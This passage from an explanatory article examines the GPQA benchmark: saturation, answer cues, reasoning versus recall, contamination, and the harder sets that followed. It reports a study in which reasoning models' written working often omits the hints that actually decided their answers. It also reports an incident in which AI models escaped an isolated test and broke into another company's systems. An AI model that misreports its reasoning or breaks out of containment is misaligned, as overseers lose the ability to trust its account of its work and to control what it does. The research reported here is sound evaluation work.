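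Older benchmarks are probably more saturated because developers have had years to work towards the same fixed target, though the study can't establish the cause. Widely cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but they were older, and the link was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with free-form answers, and keeping the test questions private made no clear difference.

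Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula. With more questions, the standard error is smaller, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. For example, listing the Diamond set with 564 questions instead of 198 lowers its index without any change in the scores. The advice to write more questions is still reasonable, because a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the study doesn't show that models take longer to master a larger test.

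Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, which supports GPQA's expensive approach. The evidence is fairly weak because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the effects of age and expertise are hard to separate. GPQA also shows that expert writing only delays saturation, since within three years the top five models were three questions apart.

In slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that models have mastered the skill. The Diamond set is better than that, because most of its answer keys seem to be right. A score of 96% therefore means that a model can answer nearly all of its questions.

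On a fixed budget, GPQA's creators had to choose between a more precise test and one with fewer faulty questions. The main set is more than twice as large as the set evaluators chose. Using it would reduce the standard error at 94% from 1.7 points to 1.1, but it passed a looser filter, so it probably has a larger share of faulty questions and a lower accuracy ceiling. Choosing the smaller set made sense when models were 20 or 30 points apart.

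## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning

A correct answer to a GPQA question doesn't necessarily show deep reasoning. A model can choose the right option because it has learned the one specialist fact that matters, because it can eliminate the other three, or because something about the options gives the answer away. AI companies and evaluators still often treat a high GPQA score as evidence of deep reasoning. Vals AI, for example, writes that the questions "require deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search".

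Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish knowledge from reasoning by how much a solver has to transform the information. Knowledge retrieval means recalling a relevant fact and using it largely unchanged. Reasoning means deriving something new through steps such as calculation, comparison or inference. Most tasks need both, so they treat the two as ends of a continuum. They point out that a single accuracy score can't show whether knowledge or reasoning produced the answers.

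These routes to a correct answer can be hard to tell apart, as in a question that Vals AI prints with its prompts. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver has to choose an energy difference that would let physicists clearly distinguish them. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. By the uncertainty principle, the energy of a state that lasts a time τ is uncertain by about ħ/τ, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth as much for the other. The energy difference has to be larger than these uncertainties, so 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is the only option that works.

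Someone who has forgotten the formula can still answer this question correctly. States that are further apart are easier to distinguish, so if only one option works, it must be the largest.

### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, which means they gave it extra training for this task. If a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

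| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Equivalent share of questions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |

The last column corrects for blind guessing. By that measure, SuperGPQA, a larger set that language models helped to build, reveals more about its answers than MMLU does, even though it has more options per question.

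Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. The makers of MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the options from four to ten, and accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, even though chance fell from 25% to 10%. Some cues are obvious once pointed out. The right answer to one biology question lists six parts of a cell, about twice as many as each of the other options. The right answer to a question about entropy is 0, the only option without a unit.

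They quote no such score for GPQA in their text, but they say it includes explicit measures to avoid these shortcuts. The experiment would be hard to run on the Diamond set. Half the set is 99 questions, which is very few for learning subtle patterns, and a score on the other 99 would have a standard error of more than four percentage points. A result near 25% would therefore be only weak evidence that the set lacks such shortcuts.

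A model that could exploit a cue doesn't necessarily do so when it can also read the question. Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning and 41% after training to look for patterns. A different model might find patterns that this one missed, so 41% isn't an upper limit on what a model can score from the options alone.

Answering from the options alone can also take understanding. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes picking the odd one out from inferring the question. GPQA's genetics example, about a cancer that affects one person in 400, has the options 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. A geneticist who saw only these numbers might notice that 1/400 is the square of 20/400, guess that the question was about carriers of a recessive gene, and choose 38/400. That arguably takes more inference than answering the full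 question.

Balepur and colleagues test for shortcuts by having three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They count a shortcut only if the models get the answer right but the question wrong. They applied the method to 12 benchmarks, including SuperGPQA but not GPQA, so there is still no good measure of how many GPQA answers a model could get from cues alone.

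### Answering without any options

Taking the options away removes both the cues and the chance to eliminate wrong answers, but it makes grading harder because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues use a method called answer matching, in which the model being tested sees only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model, the matcher, then judges whether that answer means the same thing as the answer key, which doesn't require solving the problem. A numerical answer has to be within 1% of the key.

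They first checked the method on MATH, the set of competition mathematics problems, where software can grade free-form answers reliably. They measured agreement with a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a π of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the key. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice results disagreed with the software, the model being tested had chosen the right option but failed to produce the right answer on its own.

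No software can grade GPQA's answers in this way, so two of the researchers graded free-form answers to all 198 Diamond questions by hand. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The researchers used web search and calculators and spent about five minutes on each question. They kept the 126 questions that both of them thought were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The question about the two quantum states shouldn't qualify, because any large enough energy difference would be correct. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements need subject expertise, so the selection is probably imperfect.

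They then compared 17 models on the 126 questions, with and without answer options. Without the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking in this free-form test, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout, whose weights are public, moved down.

Blind guessing explains only ten points of the 20-point fall. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses at the rest would score 70% with four options. The other ten points could come from cues or partial knowledge that rules out an option or two.

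Options also help a solver who is reasoning properly. They show what kind of answer the writer wanted, and a result that matches none of them must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually tried to solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one. On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin, which was the change for the gas alone, while the question asked for the total. That answer wasn't listed, so the model chose the closest option, 3.2.

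Free-form results for stronger models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on Diamond questions without options, and a panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. For the 11 models that had also answered the multiple-choice version, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

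The gap also appears outside science. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on 150 questions about the news, each with five options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The table shows how much of each gap would remain if the models guessed blindly whenever they couldn't produce an answer.

| Test | Free-form accuracy | Expected with options and blind guessing | Actual accuracy with options | Gain beyond guessing |
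|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond questions, average of 11 models | 51% | 63% | 66% | 3 points |
| Diamond questions, best score | 77% | 83% | 91% | 8 points |
| News questions, six models | 71% | 77% | 87% | 10 points |

For the average model, guessing accounts for most of the difference. The best score rose by more than guessing can explain, perhaps because a strong model can often rule out some of the options even when it can't produce an answer.

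Guessing can't add much to a score near the top of the scale. A model that scores 96% on four-option questions, guessing blindly when it can't find the answer, must answer about 95% correctly without guessing. If it could always narrow the options to two before guessing, that figure would be 92%. The options could account for more of the score if the model sometimes eliminated all three wrong answers.

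Chen's free-form results look better than they should because only 79 of the 130 questions had graded answers from all 18 models, and the rest were harder. All 18 models failed ten of those 79 questions, which almost never happened when they were given options. Some of the ten may be impossible to answer without the options, which would make the free-form results look worse than they should. The count of ten falls to three if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all the judges must approve.

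### Giving the same model more time to reason

Another approach keeps the questions the same and varies how long a model works on them. If a question needs only a fact, a model that knows the fact should do about as well with a short answer as with a long one. Many developers let users switch extended reasoning on or off, and Vals AI tested several models both ways.

| Model | Score without extended reasoning | Score with it | Change in points | Tokens per question |
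|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | +23.2 | 2,880 to 6,770 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65.2% | 84.3% | +19.2 | 1,830 to 6,770 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.7% | 62.4% | +14.6 | 2,170 to 5,890 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.8 | 1,760 to 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | +6.3 | 1,960 to 10,490 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | +6.3 | 1,860 to 2,920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.1% | 70.2% | +6.1 | 3,910 to 7,660 |
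| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.4% | 75.0% | +5.6 | 1,870 to 8,770 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | +4.0 | 2,490 to 9,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 76.5% | −5.1 | 6,370 to 6,290 |

Nine of the ten models did better with extended reasoning. A gain of six points on 198 questions could be luck for any one model, but if each model's result were a coin toss, at least nine of the ten would improve only about 1% of the time. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 made 31% fewer mistakes and Grok 4 Fast made 61% fewer.

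The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is weaker counterevidence than it seems. It used slightly more tokens with extended reasoning off than on, so its two runs can't show the effect of longer working. The five-point gap is also only 1.2 times its standard error.

These comparisons are better than comparing two different models, because most of what a model has learned stays the same. They are evidence against the idea that GPQA tests only facts that a model can recall at once. But they don't compare reasoning with no reasoning, since Vals AI's prompts ask for step-by-step working in both cases. A model can also use the extra text for things other than inference, such as trying to remember more facts, testing every option in turn, or simply getting as far as stating an answer.

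Missing answers can badly distort such comparisons. *D-COT* (2026) describes a training method meant to make a small model's working shorter and more orderly. On the Diamond set, a retrained model based on Qwen3-8B scored 52.9%, up from 43.0%, while using 65% fewer tokens. But the original model gave no usable answer to 31% of the questions, compared with less than 5% for the retrained one. If each missing answer gets the 25% credit expected from a guess, the retrained model scores 54.5% and the original 50.8%, so most of the improvement came from giving a usable answer more often. Still, the retrained model did at least as well with about a third of the text, so the length of the working is a poor measure of how much reasoning it contains.

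### Supplying the facts

If a model fails only because it lacks a fact, giving it the fact should be enough. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model extract general facts from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, had written for each question. The facts could not mention the question's details or reveal the answer. The small models were then tested again with these facts placed before each question.

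They also made versions of both models that were better at reasoning by training them on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. These solutions contained no science, so they should have added little scientific knowledge. The scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 448, the number of questions in GPQA's main set, so the test probably used that set.

| Model | Without the facts | With the facts |
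|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained on mathematical working | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on mathematical working | 36.2% | 53.8% |

The facts helped more than the training, adding 12 points to Qwen's score and 15 to Llama's, compared with four and eight for the training. Together they added 18 points for Qwen and 26 for Llama, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Even with the facts, all four models still got nearly half or more of the questions wrong. GPQA questions therefore seem to need both knowledge and the ability to use it, at least for models of this size.

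The experiment probably overstates the role of knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 selected which facts to use, and deciding what is relevant is a large part of solving a problem. A chemist who is told that a certain reaction reverses the arrangement of atoms around a carbon also learns that the arrangement matters to the problem. Li and colleagues accept that the facts may have narrowed the search for a solution as well as filled gaps in knowledge.

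Their next experiment shows why longer working is hard to interpret. They tested the original models and the ones trained on mathematics on the facts that the trained models had used in their working. Both knew roughly 70% of them. But an original model did better when given the facts from its trained counterpart's working than when given facts from its own. The training had apparently made the models better at recalling relevant facts they already knew. Some of the gain from extended reasoning on GPQA may therefore come from better recall.

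Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, go further and argue that such gains come mostly from recall. They built 144 pairs of science problems that need the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas in the first problem and the acidity of a solution in the second. Both require remembering a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. They argue that better reasoning should help with both problems, while better recall might help with only one.

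Abdaljalil and colleagues compared five reasoning models, or models with reasoning switched on, with standard counterparts. Looking at problems in pairs, they found 69 cases in which the reasoning version solved at least one problem that the standard version had missed. In 63 of them (91.3%), it gained on only one problem of the pair. They conclude that extended reasoning works mainly as a longer search for knowledge, at least on short problems of three to five steps.

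The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because gains were rare and would seldom occur on both problems in a pair, whatever caused them. Six pairs showed a gain on both problems, compared with about two expected if the gains had fallen at random. For the two models tested with reasoning switched on and off, switching it on corrected 29 answers and spoiled 29 others, so there may have been no real gains to explain.

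The tests also had technical problems. About 23% of the requests to the models returned no valid response, and some scores are suspiciously low. On the Diamond set, o3-mini scored 56.1% in this study but 75.5% in Vals AI's test. Qwen3-32B scored 24.2% with reasoning off and 29.8% with it on, both close to chance.

A model might also have learned to answer a particular question without being able to answer a similar one. *VeRA* (2026) presents a method for altering test questions, which produced 871 variants of the 198 Diamond questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants, and no model's score changed by more than four points, so their success evidently didn't depend on the exact original questions. But the variants are still multiple choice, and language models, not experts, validated their answers. A model that relied on specialist facts or elimination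 could also do equally well on both versions. The result is more relevant to whether models memorised the answers, which is a separate problem for a set that anyone can download.

### Whether the written working can be trusted

A model's working can show whether it reasoned only if the working is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this with 12 reasoning models, using all 198 Diamond questions and 300 from MMLU. Each model answered the questions normally, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and a language model judged whether the working acknowledged relying on the hint.

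This happened 10,276 times. Models acknowledged the hint in their working in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates combine the two question sets. Models mentioned some kinds of hint much more often than others.

| Where the hint claimed the answer came from | Share of influenced cases in which the working acknowledged it |
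|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert at Stanford | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

More accurate models tended to acknowledge the hints more often. The six with the highest Diamond scores did so 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. Young found only a weak link between a model's faithfulness and the number of parameters it uses at a time.

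The exact rates depend on the method of judging. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the two methods gave 54% and 97%. They differ partly in what they count as acknowledging a hint, since a model can mention that a professor favours an answer without admitting that it chose the answer for that reason. Young also cites an earlier study that used subtler hints and found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 75% in Young's study.

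It also matters which text evaluators read. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' private working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a tidy explanation in the final answer may leave out part of the model's working.

Young's analysis shows that a model's written working can leave out something that decided its answer. It doesn't show how often a correct Diamond answer rests on unsound working, because ordinary GPQA tests contain no planted hints and all the influenced answers in the analysis had switched to a wrong option. If the working can omit the influence of a professor's opinion, a model could also recognise the right option first and then write a derivation that leads to it. To check for that, specialists would have to grade the science in the working behind correct answers, which none of these studies did.

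### Is expert knowledge separate from reasoning?

From the New World denies that GPQA tests reasoning at all and describes it as a measure of information retrieval beyond what search engines can do. On this view, a model's lead over human experts shows that it can draw on more specialist knowledge, not that it reasons better.

The evidence supports part of this. Small models did much better when researchers gave them the right facts, and some GPQA questions need little else. For example, anyone who knows how chemists talk about chromatography can explain what it means for compounds to be "on top of each other". Models are also trained on far more text than any person could read, so a model could outscore the experts, who got about 70% on the Diamond set, without being any better at inference.

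But recall alone doesn't explain the results. The same facts helped models more if they had been trained in mathematical reasoning, and nearly every model in Vals AI's comparison improved when it could work for longer. In a comment under the critic's article, someone with a PhD in organic chemistry described a question in that field whose answer is 16. The commenter suspected that most organic chemists would have to write out all the possible products to get there, and that even then some would miss one of the starting compounds. Answering the question requires both knowing the chemistry and working out the number from it.

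Retrieval and reasoning are also hard to separate in principle, because expertise changes how much reasoning a problem takes. A physicist who has met the three-dimensional harmonic oscillator many times may remember that its third excited level has ten independent states, while a student who knows only the rule for sharing out energy has to count them. They give the same answer, one mostly by retrieval and the other mostly by reasoning, and a model could do either.

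A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can combine specialist knowledge with enough inference to recognise the right answer to a hard, well-defined question. It is much weaker evidence about inference alone, or about whether the model could produce the answer itself. A chemist who wants a reliable answer needs the model to have both knowledge and reasoning, and may not care which contributed more. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know how a model would handle a problem whose key facts nobody has written down.

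## What happens once the questions are public

The non-experts who tested GPQA's questions searched the web in 2023, before the questions were on it. Since the release that November, the questions, the answer key and discussions of individual questions have been online, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. A question is therefore Google-proof only as of a particular date, and can stop being so as soon as someone posts the answer.

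A model can get a published answer in two ways. In training contamination, the question or its answer is in the text the model learned from. In search contamination, a model with web access finds the answer while it is taking the test. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that search contamination can happen even with a benchmark that came out after the model, when training contamination is impossible. Cutting off web access during the test prevents search contamination but not training contamination.

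### How the defences fail

The creators of a benchmark can help keep its questions out of models' training data. Putting the questions in a password-protected file keeps out programs that collect web pages automatically. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, can make users accept conditions before they download a dataset, as it does for GPQA. Creators can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data to find and discard any document containing it.

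| Defence | What it is meant to stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access conditions | Automatic collection of the original file | One user posts an open copy |
| Canary string | Training on marked copies | Someone removes the string, or a developer doesn't filter for it |
| Request not to post examples | Questions appearing in blogs and papers | Nobody can enforce it |
| Blocked websites | A model opening known copies during a test | Other sites have the same questions |

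All but the last of these depend on other people cooperating. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam from which other people had removed the canary string. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced leaked GPQA questions to blogs and papers that quoted them as examples.

A leak can also start with a clerical mistake. GPQA has no training questions, but Hugging Face gives its only set of questions the default label "train". The developers of Soofi S, a German and English language model, wanted to reword the training questions from 25 benchmarks. Their software relied on the labels, so it also reworded GPQA's questions, including the Diamond set, in English and German. They disclosed the mistake in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) and withdrew their GPQA scores.

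The scores had shown no sign of the problem. Accuracy on the Diamond set rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the last part of the main training, and the model was improving by similar amounts on other tests. Outsiders discovered the problem only because the developers had published the training data, which most leading AI companies don't do.

### How many questions have leaked

Xu and colleagues looked for benchmark questions in huge collections of web text. They split each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted it as leaked if at least 80% of the stretches turned up somewhere in the collection. None of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set appeared in either of two older collections, but both predate GPQA.

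Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* found between 0.7% and 2.7% of the GPQA questions (3 to 12 questions) in each of six web crawls from 2025, compared with 9.0% to 13.5% for MMLU. Together, the six crawls contained at most 38 different GPQA questions, or 8.5% of the main set, and fewer if any question appeared in more than one crawl.

These figures could overstate how many answers leaked, because the search covered only the text of the questions, and about 30% of the leaked questions in one crawl, counting all the benchmarks, came without an answer. They could also understate it, because the search missed translations and reworded versions, and developers also train on material that isn't in public web crawls.

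A more direct method is to see whether a model can write out test questions that aren't in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tried this with four base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a later test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, every option and the right answer.

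Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 155 of the 448 GPQA questions (34.6%) in this way. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, wrote out none. Their training data may still have included the questions, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

### What a leak does to a score

A leaked question raises a score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. The size of the effect is:

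Points gained = *L* × (*m* − *a*)

Here *L* is the share of questions that leaked, *m* is the model's accuracy on them in percent, and *a* is what that accuracy would have been without the leak.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 59.2% on the main set. When Qin and colleagues counted every recited question as wrong, its score fell to 32.8%. That 26-point drop exaggerates the effect of the leak, because the model could have answered some of those questions anyway. The two scores imply that it got 118 of the 155 recited questions right (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). If it would also have got 50% of the recited questions right without the leak, the leak added 155/448 × (76 − 50), or about 9 points. That would put its score without the leak at about 50%, in line with the other three models, which scored between 48% and 51%.

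Oddly, the model missed a quarter of the questions it could recite. Reciting a question as part of a long sequence seems to differ from recalling the answer when the question appears alone.

Researchers can also leak questions on purpose and measure the result. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two small models to reason, some with half of the test questions in the training data and some with none. They paired the leaked questions with worked answers from a stronger model. They then gave some versions a round of reinforcement learning that used no test questions.

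| Model | GPQA score without the leak | With the leak | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.6% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 45.7% | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 42.8% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after reinforcement learning | 37.4% | 48.5% | 11.1 |

The gains vary a lot, probably partly by chance, but all four are far smaller than the 57-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A larger model might memorise more from the same exposure, so these gains aren't an upper limit.

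The same researchers tested ten methods for detecting contamination and found them unreliable on reasoning models. A model that passes such a check may still have trained on the questions.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues offer some reassurance in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). Their method gives a model one item from a benchmark and measures whether this makes another item from the same benchmark more predictable. It usually does if the benchmark is unfamiliar, because the first item provides useful context. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the first item is more likely to make the other less predictable. They treat a benchmark as suspicious if predictions get worse on more than 80% of its items. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested were well below that level on widely used benchmarks, and the largest models generally had the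 lowest percentages.

### Finding the answers during the test

Han and colleagues measured search contamination on GPQA. They gave the main set four times to three of Perplexity's AI agents, which search the web before answering. They then used the addresses of the pages each agent retrieved to identify copies of GPQA on Hugging Face.

| Agent | Attempts that retrieved a copy of GPQA |
|---|---|
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 1.9% |
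| Sonar Pro | 2.3% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 4.2% |

The agents were no more accurate on these attempts than on the rest. The copies could still have helped if agents tend to find them on hard questions, where they search for longer. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated the same questions, Sonar Deep Research did worse, so the copies had helped it. Across the three benchmarks in the study, blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 points. A loss of that size on 4.2% of attempts would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points.

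The check missed copies on other websites, but a further experiment suggests that they didn't matter much either. GPQA scores stayed nearly the same when the agents had no web access, and when they could see only pages from before GPQA's release. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, web access roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. Searching didn't help the non-experts much with GPQA because they couldn't find the answers, whereas current models mostly don't need to search.

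Search contamination varies between benchmarks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on medical questions from six benchmarks. The agent found pages with the answers to about a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set that draws on medical entrance exams. It found answers to only three of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

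The researchers nevertheless estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to four percentage points, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions but 20.8% on those where its searches returned no links to dataset or exam sites. This comparison assumes the two groups of questions were equally hard. Three leaked answers can add at most two points, so at least half of the gap probably has another cause.

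Evaluators can avoid most of this by cutting off web access, but even isolation can fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. A model that answers GPQA questions without tools could not do that. Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should report search contamination for each score instead of certifying a benchmark as clean, because the risk depends on how the evaluator set up the test.

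### Changing the questions

A model that has only memorised the answers should do worse when someone changes the questions. But the models in *VeRA* did equally well on the original GPQA Diamond questions and on altered versions.

A drop in scores wouldn't have proved memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a question correctly and then fail a reworded version, but in many other cases the reverse happens. Some differences that look like contamination may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

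The lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. The models also improved on other items from the same benchmark they hadn't seen in any form, by up to 22 points in controlled experiments and by 10 or 11 points when such duplicates were about as common as in real training data. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to similar benchmarks. A model trained on reworded GPQA questions could therefore do well on altered ones, or even on new questions in the same style, without doing as well on other science questions.

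### How much of the rise contamination could explain

GPT-4 was older than GPQA, so its score of 39% should be free of contamination. Models released since 2024 could all have seen the questions. To get from 39% to 96% by memorisation alone, a model would have to memorise the answers to about 93% of the questions, assuming it still got 39% of the rest right.

Memorisation on that scale is possible. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and scored 100% on it. The case against it for GPQA therefore rests on how the leading models behave, and several results point the same way:

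- Seven models all rejected a keyed answer that is probably wrong, instead of repeating it from memory.
- o1's gains over GPT-4o were almost all in physics and chemistry. A leak of the whole set should have helped in biology too, though there are few biology questions.
- Most models scored higher when they could reason for longer, which shouldn't matter much to a model that already knows the answer, unless the extra time helps it remember.
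- An AI agent solved nearly all of a set of unpublished physics problems, so strong results aren't limited to questions that are online.

Scores have also risen steadily across model generations and at several competing companies. This makes a single large leak unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Diamond score of Soofi S also rose smoothly even though its developers had trained it on the questions. Developers may also have used more and more practice questions similar to GPQA's, which would raise scores gradually without any leak. Success on unpublished problems doesn't rule out this explanation if the problems are of a familiar type.

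The measured gains from leaked GPQA questions are mostly between 4 and 11 points, in models that would otherwise have scored between 37% and 50%. The possible gain shrinks as models improve, because a model that can already answer 90% of the questions can gain at most 10 points. Leaks probably explain a few points of some models' scores and only a small part of the 57-point rise.

Leaked answers matter much more for rankings. The top ten models on Vals AI's final list are four or five questions apart, so a handful of leaked answers could change their order.

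### Whether private questions last longer

The obvious solution is to keep the questions private. In a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, far too few to settle whether privacy helps. About 48% of all the benchmarks were saturated. If privacy halved a benchmark's chance of saturation to 24%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would then have found no benefit.

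The saturation index also measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, not whether those scores are inflated. If models master a subject, their scores will bunch near the top of a private test too. Keeping the questions private could therefore prevent inflated scores without keeping the test useful for longer.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping questions private prevents only one kind of contamination, in which the test question itself enters the training data in some form. A model may still have trained on the article that the question's writer worked from, or on thousands of similar questions. It may also find the answer during the test. Training on the source article matters less for GPQA, because a scientist is supposed to have read the literature, but it would spoil a test that claimed to measure reasoning alone.

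A compromise is to publish most of the questions and hold some back, as Humanity's Last Exam did. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

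## Harder sets that followed

Most of GPQA's successors test their questions on language models instead of non-experts. Their makers gave each question to several AI models, rather than paying three people to try it with a browser, and dropped it if the models did well. This costs very little, so the new sets could be larger or harder than GPQA. It also makes questions with wrong answer keys more likely to stay in the set.

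*SuperGPQA* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere, extends the multiple-choice format to 285 graduate-level subfields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 public questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. OpenAI's FrontierScience, from December 2025, covers the same three sciences as GPQA but isn't multiple-choice.

| Set | Questions | Source | Filter | Answer format |
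|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Specialists | Two experts, three non-experts | Four options |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | Textbooks and websites | Seven models, then experts for suspicious cases | About ten options |
| HLE | 2,500 | Nearly 1,000 contributors | Up to six models, then expert reviewers | Mostly short answers |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad part | 100 | Olympiad medallists and coaches | OpenAI's models, then at least one expert | Short answers |
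| FrontierScience, Research part | 60 | Working scientists | OpenAI's models, then at least two experts | Long answers |

### Old problems with more options

SuperGPQA has at least 50 questions on each subfield, including parts of agriculture and light industry that other tests don't cover. Most of its questions are adapted from existing problems. People with PhDs, or studying for them, found these problems, preferring worked examples in textbooks. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated them into English where necessary, rewrote them as multiple-choice questions and added wrong options with help from language models.

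At first the students also chose the sources, but the experts repeatedly found these too easy or unreliable, and the project wasted much of its early budget. Some annotators, including experts, also trusted practice-exercise websites that turned out to have wrong answers. GPT-4o, o1-mini and a Gemini model often gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty steps, probably because they had been trained on those sites.

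Seven models then answered the draft questions. If several of them chose the same wrong option, the researchers treated the question as highly suspicious and sent it to an expert, who could use the web and typically spent more than 30 minutes on it. A person had to decide because, as the exercise websites show, when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the models may have memorised the same mistake. Finally, the researchers cut some of the questions that models found easy.

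SuperGPQA did not test its questions on non-experts, so despite its name it isn't Google-proof in the way GPQA is. Anyone who finds the textbook behind a question may also find the full solution.

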